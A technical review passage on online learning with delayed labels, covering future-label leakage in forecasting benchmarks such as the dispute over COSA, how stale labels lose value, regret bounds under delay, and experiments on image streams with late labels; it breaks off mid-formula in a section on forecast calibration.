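In advertising and lending, the delay depends on the outcome. An advertiser learns of a sale on the day it happens, but can't confirm that there was no sale until the counting period ends. A lender may discover a default in the third month, while a borrower who pays on time could still default until the last instalment. A learner that uses each label as it arrives would therefore receive too high a proportion of sales and defaults at first. Demand forecasts don't have this problem, because a target for the next 24 hours takes 24 hours to mature whether demand is high or low.

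Forecasting benchmarks count delays in steps, which can hide how long they are. A horizon of 720 steps is 30 days in ETTh2, which has hourly readings from an electricity transformer. It is seven and a half days in ETTm1, which has a reading every 15 minutes, and about two years in Exchange Rate, which has one value a day. On Exchange Rate, a method that needs the complete target one step after the forecast would require values from up to about two years in the future.

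### Updating on values that have not happened

Much research on online forecasting uses a test in which the delay is always one step. Fentazi and colleagues trace this test to FSNet (2023), a neural network designed to adapt quickly to recent data. The model forecasts H steps, receives the complete target one step later, updates and forecasts again. This procedure is sound when H is 1, as in predicting the next word. With a longer horizon, the model receives H − 1 values that have not yet occurred.

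With a forecast horizon of H = 3, the update at time 6 trains the model on the values for times 6, 7 and 8, which are the target of the forecast made at time 5. Only the value for time 6 is known by then. The model next forecasts times 7, 8 and 9, so it has already trained on two of the three values used to score it. With H = 24, it has trained on 23 of the 24.

Suppose demand is 60 gigawatts up to time 6 and 54 from time 7, when a lockdown begins. The frozen model keeps forecasting 60. A simple adapter corrects that forecast by adding the model's average error on the latest target the adapter is allowed to use.

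- With the next-step update, the target at time 6 is 60, 54 and 54. The errors are 0, −6 and −6, so the correction is −4 and the adapter forecasts 56 for times 7 to 9. The squared error is 4.
- With the real delay, the newest complete target at time 6 belongs to the forecast made at time 3. Its values are 60, 60 and 60, so the correction is zero and the adapter forecasts 60. The squared error is 36.

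The leaking adapter responds to a lockdown that has not started. Its error looks nine times smaller than that of an identical adapter tested without the leak, but no operator could get this benefit.

OneNet (2023), which combines two forecasters and adjusts their weights based on recent errors, used the next-step update for its main results. Its appendix also tested methods with delayed feedback, and Fentazi and colleagues describe the result as a collapse. Two later methods, Act-Now (2024) and DSOF (2025), made the correction in their main evaluations. According to Wang and colleagues, both avoid scoring a model on time steps already used to update it. Fentazi and colleagues' 2026 audit keeps the next-step update only as a reference. In that audit, removing the leak raised one simple adapter's error by up to 110%.

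### How large the gap is

Zhao and Shen compared the next-step update with one that respects the delay. They tested FSNet, OneNet and PatchTST, a widely used transformer-based forecaster, on five benchmarks: ETTh2, ETTm1, weather measurements, the electricity consumption of 321 customers and road occupancy. They trained each model on the first 20% of a dataset, then kept updating it as the rest arrived. The forecast horizons were 24, 48 and 96 steps.

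Before each forecast, the model took one gradient step on one example. This was the newest example with a complete target, from H steps earlier, under the real delay, and the example from one step earlier, with future values in its target, under the next-step update. Everything else was the same, and the researchers averaged the results over three random seeds.

The table gives the MSE for some of the combinations, first with the next-step update and then with the real delay.

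| Dataset and horizon | FSNet | OneNet | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2, 24 steps | 0.687 → 3.079 (+348%) | 0.532 → 2.965 (+457%) | 1.664 → 2.092 (+26%) |
| ETTm1, 48 steps | 0.724 → 0.923 (+27%) | 0.173 → 1.547 (+794%) | 0.240 → 0.598 (+149%) |
| Electricity, 24 steps | 5.668 → 6.143 (+8%) | 2.074 → 9.757 (+370%) | 4.085 → 4.143 (+1%) |

Zhao and Shen report that the real delay raised the error by 107% on average. The 45 individual increases range from 1% to 794%, with a plain mean of about 180% and a median of 59%. The 107% must therefore come from some other way of averaging. The increase depends heavily on the model, so a single figure is not much use. On the electricity data, it was 1% to 3% for PatchTST and 370% to 416% for OneNet.

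The gap was usually wider at longer forecast horizons. For FSNet on ETTh2, it grew from 348% at 24 steps to 472% at 96. In some cases it narrowed, as for OneNet on ETTm1, where it fell from 794% at 48 steps to 452% at 96.

The leak also changed the ranking. On ETTm1 at 48 steps, OneNet had the lowest error of the three models with the next-step update and the highest with the real delay. PatchTST was the most accurate model in every comparison under the real delay. Zhao and Shen attribute OneNet's drop in rank to its having many parameters and overfitting the newest examples. Fitting the newest example closely lowers error when that example contains most of the next answer, as it did in the older test, but raises error in real use.

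### Lost leakage and real staleness

Zhao and Shen call the next-step update "Optimal", while noting that it is infeasible, and they read the gap as evidence of concept drift between the newest usable example and the current one. The next-step update uses a more recent example, so drift is probably part of the explanation. But that example also contains most of the values that the model is about to predict, which would produce a gap even if the data never drifted.

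To see this, take a series that fluctuates at random around a constant mean, with a variance of 1 and each value independent of the others. A frozen model that always forecasts the mean has an MSE of 1, and no fair method can do better. Now add the averaging adapter from the lockdown example, again with H = 3.

With the next-step update, the adapter's average already includes two of the three values to be forecast. The expected squared error is 2/3 for each of these and 4/3 for the remaining one, so the MSE is 8/9, or about 0.89, and the adapter appears to beat the best possible forecast. With the real delay, the average contains only past noise, and the MSE rises by 50% to 4/3, or about 1.33. This increase occurs even though the series' statistical behaviour never changes and an old label is as good as a new one.

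The measured gap therefore does not estimate how much stale labels harm performance. Comparing two delays that are both at least H, such as H and 2H, isolates staleness more cleanly because neither lets the model use future information. Fentazi and colleagues built their audit this way, with d as a variable.

The gap also does not show whether adaptation is worthwhile. Zhao and Shen's comparison of the two updates has no frozen model in it. In the random series, the fairly tested adapter was worse than leaving the model alone, while the leaking one seemed to be an improvement. Only the frozen baseline reveals that the adapter does harm. (Zhao and Shen's remedy for the drift is a method called Proceed, which estimates how far the current inputs have moved from the newest labelled example and adjusts the model accordingly.)

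### The dispute over COSA

The problem has reappeared in test-time adaptation. *COSA* (Im and Kwon, 2026) presents a small linear module that corrects the output of a frozen forecaster. It reports lower error than two earlier adaptation methods in every comparison, across six datasets, six forecasters and four horizons. The gains were largest at the longest horizon, 720 steps, where COSA with updates after every 48 forecasts reduced the frozen models' MSE by 32% on average.

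Im and Kwon call COSA's protocol leakage-free and write that adaptation uses "only previously revealed ground truth, never current or future labels". Wang and colleagues argue instead that COSA updates on targets that may not have matured by the time of the next forecasts. Jeon, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this label leakage in *DBCM*. They say COSA makes and scores a batch of forecasts, then updates on that batch's complete targets, whether or not the values have occurred yet.

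Suppose a model with a horizon of 720 makes 48 forecasts at times 0 to 47 and then updates on their complete targets. The last forecast covers times 48 to 767. When the model makes its next forecast, at time 48, only one of those 720 values has happened, and the other 719 are still in the future. The next forecast covers times 49 to 768, so the model has to predict all 719.

The earlier targets in the batch are also mostly unobserved. The first covers times 1 to 720, of which only 48 have happened. Counting each target separately, the batch contains 34,560 values, and only 1,176 of them (3.4%) have been observed by time 48. If the learner waited for every target to be fully observed, it could not use the batch until time 767, which is about two years later on the exchange-rate data.

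#### What the paper's text settles

Im and Kwon describe four steps: predict, correct the prediction, observe the true values after a delay Δ ≥ 0, and update on the most recent B pairs of forecasts and targets. There is no leakage if the observation step lasts until all 720 values are in. But they require only that Δ not be negative, and never say that it must be at least as long as the horizon. Their pseudocode takes in successive batches of forecasts and true targets and also contains no check that the targets have matured, though a program could check this before passing the batches on.

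Their conclusion also hints that the method needs complete targets sooner than a live system could supply them. It says that the method relies on full ground truth and that extending it to partial observations "would enable real-time deployment". Im and Kwon list the same extension as future work in their conference slides. Yet a method that waited for targets to mature could already run in real time, only with older data. They may only have meant that partial targets would allow a faster response.

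#### What the results suggest

Im and Kwon also varied the batch size. The next table lists the average errors they reported, alongside the share of target values that would still be in the future if the method updated immediately after each batch of 48.

| Horizon | Values still in the future, batch of 48 | Frozen MSE | COSA MSE, batch of 48 | COSA MSE, batch of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 74% | 0.2545 | 0.2398 | 0.1908 |
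| 192 | 87% | 0.3144 | 0.2848 | 0.1900 |
| 336 | 93% | 0.3839 | 0.3013 | 0.1837 |
| 720 | 97% | 0.5539 | 0.3286 | 0.1811 |

For the frozen models, error more than doubles when the horizon grows from 96 steps to 720. With batches of 8, COSA's error falls slightly instead. Leakage would easily explain this, because with small batches and long horizons the update already uses almost all of the values to be forecast next. Im and Kwon attribute the advantage of small batches to more frequent updates, which is plausible in itself. But if only matured targets were allowed, the newest usable target at a horizon of 720 would be at least 720 steps old, however small the batches were, and it is hard to see how data that old could make 720 steps easier to predict than 96.

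Larger gains at long horizons are not by themselves a sign of leakage. When Jeon and colleagues let TAFAS, Kim and colleagues' method, update only on values that had already been observed, its average gain still grew from 2.8% at 96 steps to 5.5% at 720. A frozen model may make more correctable mistakes at longer horizons. However, COSA's gains are several times larger, and that explanation would not account for an error that falls as the horizon grows.

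Jeon and colleagues also ran COSA with the update rule they consider leaky, and got much smaller gains than Im and Kwon had published. Both groups tested the iTransformer forecaster on the weather data at 720 steps, and their frozen models had almost the same error, 0.358 and 0.357. COSA lowered it to 0.332 in Jeon and colleagues' run and to 0.248 in the original paper. On Exchange Rate at the same horizon, COSA reduced the error by 20% in the rerun and 60% in the original. Either the two implementations differ in some other important way or the rerun does not reproduce the original rule, so the rerun cannot show how much of the published gain is due to leakage.

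The same researchers tested their module, DBCM, under both protocols, which shows the effect of the disputed rule more directly. With iTransformer on Exchange Rate at 720 steps, the error was 0.818 with observed values only and 0.598 with the disputed rule. At 96 steps the errors were almost equal, at 0.086 and 0.085. On one of the transformer datasets, leakage raised the error at 720 steps from 0.299 to 0.330. Averaged over all 24 combinations of dataset and horizon, the disputed rule lowered the error by only about 2%. The protocols also differ in another way, since the one with observed values lets the module revise the later part of a forecast after the first values have come in.

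#### The released code

Fentazi and colleagues worked from COSA's released code, and their account supports Im and Kwon. They describe the protocol as leakage-free. To simulate extra lag, they shifted the triggers that signal to each method that a target has matured, and they say this changes nothing when the extra lag is zero. That implies the code already waited until targets matured before using them, which contradicts Jeon and colleagues' description.

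This doesn't rule out leakage in the published results, for two reasons. First, Fentazi and colleagues used a horizon of 24 steps, where far less of each target would be in the future than at 720, so their runs are weak evidence about the gains at 720 steps. Second, they report that the code updates on partially observed targets, which Im and Kwon's paper and slides both list as future work, so Fentazi and colleagues may not have run the code that produced the published figures.

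Leakage probably explains at least part of COSA's gains at long horizons. The main evidence is that the errors fall as the horizon grows. This is not proven, and it would not mean that the module is useless, but the 32% reduction is not a reliable estimate of what an operator would get.

A simple experiment on the original code would settle whether the method uses future data. One could replace every value after some time t in the test data with random numbers and run the method again. If the method uses only past data, its forecasts up to and including time t will be exactly the same, so any change in them means it has used future data.

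## Why old labels lose value

Without leakage, the newest label a learner can use is d steps old. The label is correct, but it shows the model's error at that time, and the model's errors may have changed since.

### A drifting error

An invented example shows how quickly a label can lose its value. Suppose the frozen demand model's error has mean zero and variance V, so its average squared error is V. Errors one step apart have correlation r, and errors d steps apart have correlation r^d. Each label reveals the exact error, but arrives d steps late.

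If an adapter subtracts the newest known error in full, the remaining squared error averages V + V − 2r^d·V, or 2(1 − r^d)V. If it first shrinks the old error by multiplying it by r^d, what remains is (1 − r^(2d))V. Doing nothing leaves V. With r = 0.97, the results are:

| Delay d | Do nothing | Full correction | Shrunk correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V | 0.06V | 0.06V |
| 12 | V | 0.61V | 0.52V |
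| 24 | V | 1.04V | 0.77V |
| 30 | V | 1.20V | 0.84V |
| 48 | V | 1.54V | 0.95V |

At a delay of 24 steps, the full correction does worse than the frozen model, even though every label is correct. It helps only while r^d is above one half, which here means up to 22 steps. After that, the old error is too weakly correlated with the current one, so subtracting it adds more error than it removes. The shrunk correction never does worse than the frozen model, but its advantage falls as the delay grows.

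The adapter can work without a precise estimate of r. Subtracting a fraction k of the old error leaves (1 − 2k·r^d + k²)V, which is below V for any k between 0 and 2r^d. At a delay of 24 steps, any fraction up to 0.96 helps. But this range narrows as the delay grows. The best fraction at 12 steps is 0.69, and using it at 48 steps leaves 1.16V, which is worse than no correction.

The correlation between real demand errors decays less smoothly. Many of these errors follow a daily cycle, so an error from 24 hours ago may predict the current error better than one from 12 hours ago. The formulas still hold if the measured correlation between errors d steps apart replaces r^d.

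Flood forecasters face the same problem when they correct a river model with the latest flow measurement. *Can discharge assimilation methods be used to improve flood forecasting* (2009) describes how the effect of this correction fades at a rate that depends on the model and the river basin. It compares how long the effect lasts with the lag since the last measurement plus the lead time of the forecast. That sum corresponds to d, the extra lag plus the horizon.

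### Slower learning and a way back

The example suggests that an adapter should learn more cautiously as the delay grows. Fentazi and colleagues saw this when they chose the best settings for each delay in hindsight. The best learning rate for gradient-based adapters fell as labels got older. Among filters that discount older labels by a constant factor per step, the best ones at longer delays discounted them more slowly.

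The drifting error shows one reason why a longer memory can help. Suppose an adapter subtracts a weighted average of all known errors, with each weight 10% smaller than the next newer one. At 12 steps this leaves 0.68V, which is worse than the 0.61V left by subtracting only the newest error. At 24 steps it leaves 1.02V, slightly better than 1.04V with the newest error alone. The average moves less than the newest error, so subtracting it does less damage when the labels are out of date. At 24 steps it is still worse than doing nothing, because averaging alone does not shrink the correction enough.

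An adapter therefore also needs to be able to fall back to the frozen model. The shrunk correction does this automatically, since r^d goes to zero as the delay grows. ELF-mix, a method in Fentazi and colleagues' audit, has a similar effect. It fits a linear forecaster to matured targets and mixes its output with the frozen forecast, giving more weight to whichever has had the smaller error. On ETTh2 with labels 96 steps old, where several other adapters did worse than the frozen model, ELF-mix was statistically indistinguishable from it.

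### Old labels or fresh inputs

An unlabelled method avoids the delay but has to infer the error from the inputs. Suppose that after its correction an average squared error of U remains. Delayed labels, properly shrunk, are better when

(1 − r^(2d))V < U

If U is below V, this is the same as

d < ln(1 − U/V) / (2 ln r)

With r = 0.97 and U = 0.6V, delayed labels work better than unlabelled test data up to a delay of 15 steps. If the error drifts more slowly, with r = 0.99, this limit rises to 45 steps.

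If U is at least V, adapting with delayed labels works better than adapting from unlabelled data at every delay, although the gain may be tiny. This happens when a concept shift doesn't change the inputs, as in the overnight swap of cats and dogs. It can also happen when the inputs are misleading. For example, an adapter that treated the fall in demand during the lockdown as a fault in the inputs could easily have a U above V.

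The operator can use old labels to estimate V and r, and to measure how well the unlabelled method was doing d steps ago. The method's current U remains unknown until the next labels arrive.

### A permanent jump

Old labels affect the model differently when the error changes once and then stays constant. Suppose labels arrive 24 hours late, and the error is zero until a lockdown begins and J from then on. For the first day of the lockdown, every usable label comes from before it and shows no error. In *DT-GOL*, Wang, You and colleagues (2026) call this period the "blind adaptation zone" and warn that a model updating on such labels keeps learning a relation that no longer holds. The old labels do the most harm if the model has already begun to adjust by other means, because updating on them moves it back towards the old relation.

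After that day, the labels are right again, and they stay right however old they get. Over the first ten days, the frozen model accumulates a squared error of 240J², while the full correction accumulates 24J², all of it on the first day. Multiplying the correction by 0.48, which was best for the drifting error, removes just under half of J from each later hour's error and gives a total of 82J². A cautious correction therefore leaves much more error than a full one after a permanent change. This fits the French lockdown, where the Kalman filter did much better when it could discount what it had learned before.

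A temporary change is harder to correct for. Suppose a strike closes factories for exactly one day. The full correction misses the strike, then lowers the forecasts for the following day, when the factories are open again. The total squared error doubles from 24J² to 48J². In general, a full correction reduces the total error only if the change lasts more than twice as long as the delay, and forecasters may not know on the first day how long it will last.

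Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, tested label delay on artificial streams of 100,000 examples. The rule linking inputs to labels changed once, halfway through each stream, either instantly or over 10,000 examples. The labels arrived 2,500, 10,000 or 20,000 examples late. For the gradual change, Awad and Sengar call these delays safe, boundary and unsafe, because the delays are a quarter as long as the change, the same length and twice as long.

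Performance fell as the delay grew in all six streams, with no clear difference between instant and gradual changes. The ratio of the delay to the duration of the change therefore can't be the whole explanation, since even the shortest delay was thousands of times longer than an instant change. A simpler explanation is that a learner d steps behind a single change loses roughly d steps' worth of accuracy, whether the change is fast or slow. Some of the loss would also occur without any change, because these learners train only on the stream and receive no labels until d examples have passed.

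One exception was a learner that takes the latest known labels as extra inputs. It improved slightly at the shortest delay but got worse at the longer ones. Awad and Sengar's explanation, which matches the drifting error, is that old labels help only while they still correlate with the present and mislead the learner after that.

### Regret and interleaved learners

The theory of online learning offers guarantees that don't depend on a particular model of drift. It measures a learner by its regret. Let x_t be the learner's choice at step t and f_t(x) the loss that any choice x would have had at that step. For the demand forecaster, x could be the size of a correction and f_t(x) the squared error after applying it. Regret over T steps is

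R_T = Σ f_t(x_t) − min over x of Σ f_t(x)

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. When feedback is immediate and the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips to get stuck in), standard methods keep regret after T steps below a constant times √T, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero as T grows.

*On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (Weinberger and Ordentlich, 2002) extended this to late feedback by running several copies of a learner in turn. For hourly forecasts with a 24-hour delay, there are 24 copies, each making the forecast for one hour of the day. When a copy's turn comes again, the label for its previous forecast has just arrived, so each copy works as it would without a delay.

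Each of the d copies makes T/d forecasts and has a regret of at most c√(T/d), for some constant c. Together they have at most

d · c√(T/d) = c√(dT)

The copies' regrets can be added in this way because one fixed choice for all of them cannot beat the best separate choice for each. (The papers give immediate feedback a delay of zero, so they write d + 1 where this formula has d.)

For hourly forecasts over a year, T is 8,760. With c = 1, the bound rises from 94 without a delay to 459 with a delay of 24. Each copy learns from only 365 labels, so the forecaster needs 24 years to reach the average regret that immediate labels would allow in one year.

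No learner can avoid this in the worst case. Suppose labels arrive d steps late, and the losses stay the same within each block of d steps but change unpredictably between blocks. The first label from a block then becomes usable only after the block has ended. Over T steps, the learner in effect makes only T/d separate decisions, each of which counts d times. Weinberger and Ordentlich proved that splitting the sequence among copies of a learner minimises worst-case regret when there are finitely many choices and outcomes.

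Qiu, Esposito and Zhang (2025) report in *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* that the copies need a lot of computing resources and perform poorly in experiments. A single learner that applies each label when it arrives can also reach a bound proportional to √(dT) if it takes smaller steps.

Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, split the regret of a single learner into the regret it would have without a delay and an added term for how far its choices move while labels are outstanding. Smaller steps reduce the added term but slow the learning. With a constant delay of 24, the usual compromise is a step about √24, or 4.9, times smaller than with immediate labels. The drifting-error example leads to the same advice, but this analysis assumes nothing about how the error drifts.

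### When delay multiplies regret and when it adds to it

In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay multiplies the regret bound in adversarial problems, where outcomes can follow any pattern. In their stochastic problems, where each outcome is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, delay only adds to regret.

The additive result holds in the stochastic case because a label from last week is as informative as one from an hour ago. The learner loses only what it could have learned from labels that haven't arrived. Joulani and colleagues bound the extra regret by the number of outstanding labels for each wrong option, times the loss from choosing that option. This amount doesn't grow with T if the delay is fixed. The permanent jump similarly adds d·J² once, after which the delay no longer matters.

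Joulani and colleagues noted that they had matching lower bounds only for full information, where the learner finds out how every option would have done. A demand forecaster has full information because it can calculate the error of any correction once the true demand is known. An advertiser learns only how people responded to the advertisement it showed, which makes its task a bandit problem.

For bandits, the multiplied bound turned out to be too pessimistic. Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, studied a learner that chooses among K options using N possible rules. If D is the sum of all the delays, their regret bound is of the order of

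√(KT ln N) + √(D ln N)

and they prove that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. With ten advertisements and a constant delay of 24 steps, the multiplied form would be proportional to √(10 × 24), or 15.5. The newer form is proportional to √10 + √24, or 8.1. The delay becomes the larger of the two terms only when it exceeds the number of options.

The same researchers also show that delay can badly affect an unstable learner. They construct problems in which the underlying regression method makes no errors with immediate feedback, but a delay of one extra step makes regret grow in proportion to T. The method's predictions can change completely from one step to the next, so its previous answer is useless. Their guarantee for learners built on a regression method therefore requires that method's predictions to change only a little at a time.

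Other recent results help mainly when delays are irregular. For strongly curved losses, such as the squared error of a single correction, regret without a delay grows only with ln T. Earlier bounds multiplied this by the longest delay, so one meter reading that arrived a year late could make the bound too loose to be useful. Qiu, Esposito and Zhang replaced the longest delay with the largest number of labels outstanding at once, which a single late reading raises by only one. Ryabchenko and colleagues achieve the same rate by adapting learners designed for immediate labels to handle delayed ones, without knowing the delays in advance. A grid company whose labels always arrive after 30 hours gains little from either result, because about 30 labels are always outstanding.

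### A moving best choice

Most of these theorems compare the learner with one fixed choice. If making no correction is an allowed choice, a small regret guarantees that the adapter will not do much worse than the frozen model over a long period. Subtracting the newest error in full has no such guarantee. In the drifting-error example with a delay of 24, this method's regret grows by about 0.04V at every step.

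Low regret doesn't mean adaptation is useful. The drifting error averages to zero over a long period, so the best fixed correction is almost no correction. The frozen model has very little regret against it, even though a suitably shrunk correction would remove 23% of the model's squared error. Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays*, call comparison with a fixed choice "only meaningful for stationary environments".

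They use dynamic regret instead, which compares the learner with a sequence of choices u_1, …, u_T that may change at every step. The bound depends on how far the sequence moves in total, known as its path length:

P_T = Σ |u_t − u_(t−1)|

Their method's dynamic regret is at most of order √(dT(P_T + 1)), where d is the longest delay, and they prove that no method can do better in the worst case. It runs several learners with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have done best so far. But the evidence about which learners are best also arrives late, and Fentazi and colleagues found that choosing among filters by their past errors can fail badly under delay.

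After a permanent jump, the best correction moves once, so P_T stays fixed and the average regret still shrinks to zero. When the error keeps drifting, the best correction moves at every step, so P_T and the bound both grow in proportion to T. The bound then no longer guarantees that the average regret shrinks. Similarly, in the drifting-error example, even the best-shrunk correction leaves 0.77V at a delay of 24, however long the adapter runs.

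*Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that depends on the total delay instead of the longest delay, even when labels arrive out of order and the size of the correction has no preset limit. Each outstanding label increases the penalty for changing the correction, so the learner changes it less when many labels are missing. This bound also grows in proportion to T under steady drift.

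All the dynamic bounds assume convex losses. Squared error is convex for a linear correction but generally not for a neural-network adapter, so the bounds do not cover such adapters.

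## Delayed labels against fresh unlabelled inputs, and ways to combine them

Regret bounds describe the worst case and give little indication of how much delay harms a neural network's performance on real data. Botos and colleagues measured this effect on four image streams. They also tested whether using the newest images, whose labels had not yet arrived, could make up for the delay. They first posted the work in 2023, and its results on unlabelled data cover only methods from 2020 to 2023.

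### Four image streams with late labels

| Stream | Pictures | Task |
|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 39 million photographs, 2007 to 2014 | Say which of 712 places the photograph comes from |
| CGLM | 430,000 photographs of landmarks | Name the landmark, out of 10,788 |
| FMoW | Satellite images, 2002 to 2017 | Identify the type of land |
| Yearbook | 33,431 American high-school portraits, 1930 to 2013 | Say whether the student is male or female |

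The pictures arrive in date order, in batches of 128 (64 for CGLM), and each label comes 10, 50 or 100 batches after its picture. The baseline does not train on a picture until its label arrives. It then trains on the newest labelled batch and a random batch from a memory of about half a million older examples. This table gives the percentage of correct predictions over the whole stream.

| Stream | No delay | Delay 10 | Delay 50 | Delay 100 |
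|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 20.3 | 15.8 | 12.8 | 11.7 |
| CGLM | 24.1 | 16.3 | 15.3 | 14.8 |
| FMoW | 63.0 | 60.5 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Yearbook | 97.0 | 92.0 | 76.5 | 63.0 |

On CLOC, the first 10 batches of delay reduced accuracy more than the next 90. On CGLM, they accounted for 7.8 of the 9.3 points lost. A steep early loss fits the drifting-error example, but Botos and colleagues also mention another cause. Pictures of the same category tend to arrive in bursts, so a learner with immediate labels can often guess the next label from the last few without looking at the picture. Even a short delay prevents this. Some of the lost accuracy therefore had little to do with recognising pictures, and unlabelled data would not restore it.

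The Yearbook delays correspond to 3, 17 and 34 years. This stream has only about 260 batches, so at a delay of 100 the model receives no labels for more than a third of it and can only guess. Guessing right half the time instead of 97% of the time would alone account for about 18 of the 34 points lost. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from a concept shift. Long hair became common among boys around 1970, and Botos and colleagues think their classifiers had relied on hairstyle. Accuracy dipped even with immediate labels, but with delayed labels it dipped further and took longer to recover.

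Taking more gradient steps per batch improved accuracy on CGLM but not on CLOC. In supplementary runs on CLOC with a delay of 100, accuracy stayed between 9.3% and 9.6% however many steps the learner took. On CGLM, taking twelve steps instead of one raised accuracy from 3.4% to 12.8%.

### Adding an unlabelled step

To judge a remedy, Botos and colleagues compute how much of the lost accuracy it recovers:

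R = (A_method − A_delayed) / (A_immediate − A_delayed)

Here A_delayed and A_immediate are the baseline's accuracies with delayed and immediate labels. A score of 100% means the method recovered all the accuracy lost to the delay, and a negative score means it did worse than the delayed baseline.

They tried Tent, EATA, SAR and CoTTA, which learn from the model's own predictions, and reported the best of them for each setting. Every learner had the same number of gradient steps per batch: 2 on CLOC, 8 on CGLM and 16 on the other two streams. The unlabelled methods used all but one of these steps for ordinary training on delayed labels. For the last step, they copied the model, updated the copy on the newest batch without labels, and used it to predict the next batch. They worked on a copy because unlabelled updates had badly disrupted the main model in earlier trials.

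The next table gives the change in accuracy compared with the delayed baseline, in points, with the recovery score in brackets.

| Stream | Delay 10 | Delay 50 | Delay 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | −3.9 (−87%) | −3.3 (−44%) | −3.1 (−36%) |
| CGLM | −6.0 (−77%) | −5.9 (−67%) | −5.8 (−62%) |
| FMoW | −12.0 (−480%) | −11.8 (−227%) | −11.8 (−159%) |
| Yearbook | +0.2 (4%) | +2.4 (11%) | +3.8 (11%) |

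On three streams, the unlabelled step made results worse. Measured in points, the harm hardly depends on how old the labels are. It looks smaller in the recovery scores as the delay grows, mostly because the same drop is divided by a larger gap.

The FMoW percentages are so extreme because delay reduced accuracy only slightly on that stream. The paper gives the accuracy gaps as 2.5, 5.2 and 7.4 points in one passage and as 2.5, 3.2 and 4.4 in another. The accuracies above and all the recovery scores agree with the first set, so the second looks like a misprint that affects no result.

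### Was it a fair test?

Botos and colleagues suggest that their streams break the assumptions behind these methods. Test-time adaptation normally has a fully trained model that works well, and plenty of unlabelled data from a fixed distribution. In their streams, the model was still learning, and there were only a few images from the newest distribution.

This is plausible for CLOC and CGLM, where the baseline was wrong more than four times out of five and its confident predictions were unreliable. It is less convincing for FMoW, where the baseline was right about 60% of the time and adaptation still lowered accuracy by 12 points.

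The way they counted computation explains part of the result on CLOC, because the unlabelled step replaced one of only two supervised steps. In the supplementary runs with a delay of 10, two supervised steps gave 13.5% accuracy, one gave 12.0%, and one supervised step plus one unlabelled step gave 11.0%. So 1.5 of the 2.5 points lost came from doing less supervised training, and the other point came from the unlabelled step itself.

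The lost supervised step matters much less on the other streams. On CGLM, going from eight supervised steps to six reduced performance by 1.4 points, whereas replacing one of the eight with an unlabelled step reduced it by 5.8. In another respect, the budget favoured the unlabelled methods, because it counted only backward passes through the network. It did not count the predictions that some of these methods also compute for up to 32 altered versions of each picture.

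In the supplementary results, after tuning, all four unlabelled methods scored 7.6% on CGLM at a delay of 10, and all four scored 11.0% on CLOC. The paper doesn't discuss this agreement. The methods use different losses and filters, so the matching scores suggest a shared cause. My best guess is the normalisation statistics, which these methods usually recompute from the test batch.

When pictures arrive in bursts, the class mix in a batch of 64 is very different from the mix across all 10,788 landmarks. The experiment also scored each adapted copy on the next batch, whereas Tent normally predicts labels for the same batch whose statistics it has just measured. Repeating the runs with the training statistics left in place would show whether the batch statistics are the cause.

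The experiment is therefore good evidence against using these four methods in this way, but weaker evidence against using unlabelled data in general. Botos and colleagues also tested self-supervised learning, which trains the network to produce similar features for altered versions of the same picture. At equal computation, it too did worse than the baseline on the three larger streams. But on the first tenth of CLOC, with a delay of 10 and equal numbers of supervised steps, three of six self-supervised methods beat the baseline. With five supervised steps per batch, the best of them reached 9.6% and the baseline 7.5%. The baseline reached only 7.4% when its steps were doubled to match the total computation, so using delayed labels alone was not always better at equal computation.

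### Replaying old examples that resemble new pictures

The remedy that Botos and colleagues propose uses the new pictures only to decide which old labels to train on. They call it Importance Weighted Memory Sampling. For each new batch it works as follows:

1. The model predicts a class for each new picture.
2. The program finds the examples in memory whose true label is that class.
3. It measures how similar their features are to those of the new picture.
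4. It draws one of these examples at random, favouring the more similar ones.
5. The model trains on the drawn examples, with their true labels, in place of the newest labelled batch.

If the prediction in step 1 is wrong, the model trains on a less relevant example, but that example's label is still correct. With pseudo-labels, the same mistake would become a wrong training target. The method also needs little extra computation, because the program stores each picture's features when it first makes a prediction and reuses them later.

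| Stream | Recovery, delay 10 | Delay 50 | Delay 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| CGLM | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| FMoW | 140% | 67% | 45% |
| Yearbook | 2% | 3% | 5% |

(The Yearbook row follows from the paper's accuracies. Its text gives 1%, 0% and 0%, which is almost nothing either way.)

The recovery score compares replay with a baseline that uses immediate labels but trains on less well-chosen examples, so a recovery of 100% does not mean that replay has cancelled the delay. On older held-out CGLM images, replay reached about 57% and the baseline 32%, so replay is a better way to train on this stream. That also explains how its recovery could reach 140% on FMoW.

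Part of the gain comes from dropping the newest labelled batch, not from using the new pictures. In a separate run on CGLM with a delay of 10, the baseline scored 14.8%. Replacing its newest labelled batch with a second random batch from memory raised this to 18.4%, and choosing examples similar to the new pictures raised it to 23.3%. The newest labels were less useful for training than a random selection of older ones, probably because the model overfitted to a burst of pictures that had already passed. Predicting the class first is also essential. Replay based on similarity alone reached 15.7%, against 23.5% for the two-stage version.

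Replay changes the mix of inputs the model trains on, much like the reweighting method for covariate shift, and both assume that old answers still hold for similar inputs. This assumption fails on Yearbook. When the model predicts that a long-haired boy in a 1970 portrait is a girl, replay retrieves earlier portraits of long-haired girls and strengthens the outdated rule. CLOC has a different problem because many of its photographs contain no clue to their location. A close-up of a flower may look much like another taken on a different continent.

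### Finding similar periods in a time series

Forecasters can select old examples in the same way. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Calibration of Time-Series Forecasting* that a forecaster can be right on average and still be consistently wrong in particular contexts, such as one phase of a yearly cycle. A demand model might forecast 1 gigawatt too much every Monday and 1 gigawatt too little every Saturday. Its average error would be zero, but both mistakes would be easy to correct.

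They measure this with the mutual information between the forecast error e and the context c:

I(e; c) = average over c of KL( p(e | c) ‖ p(e) )

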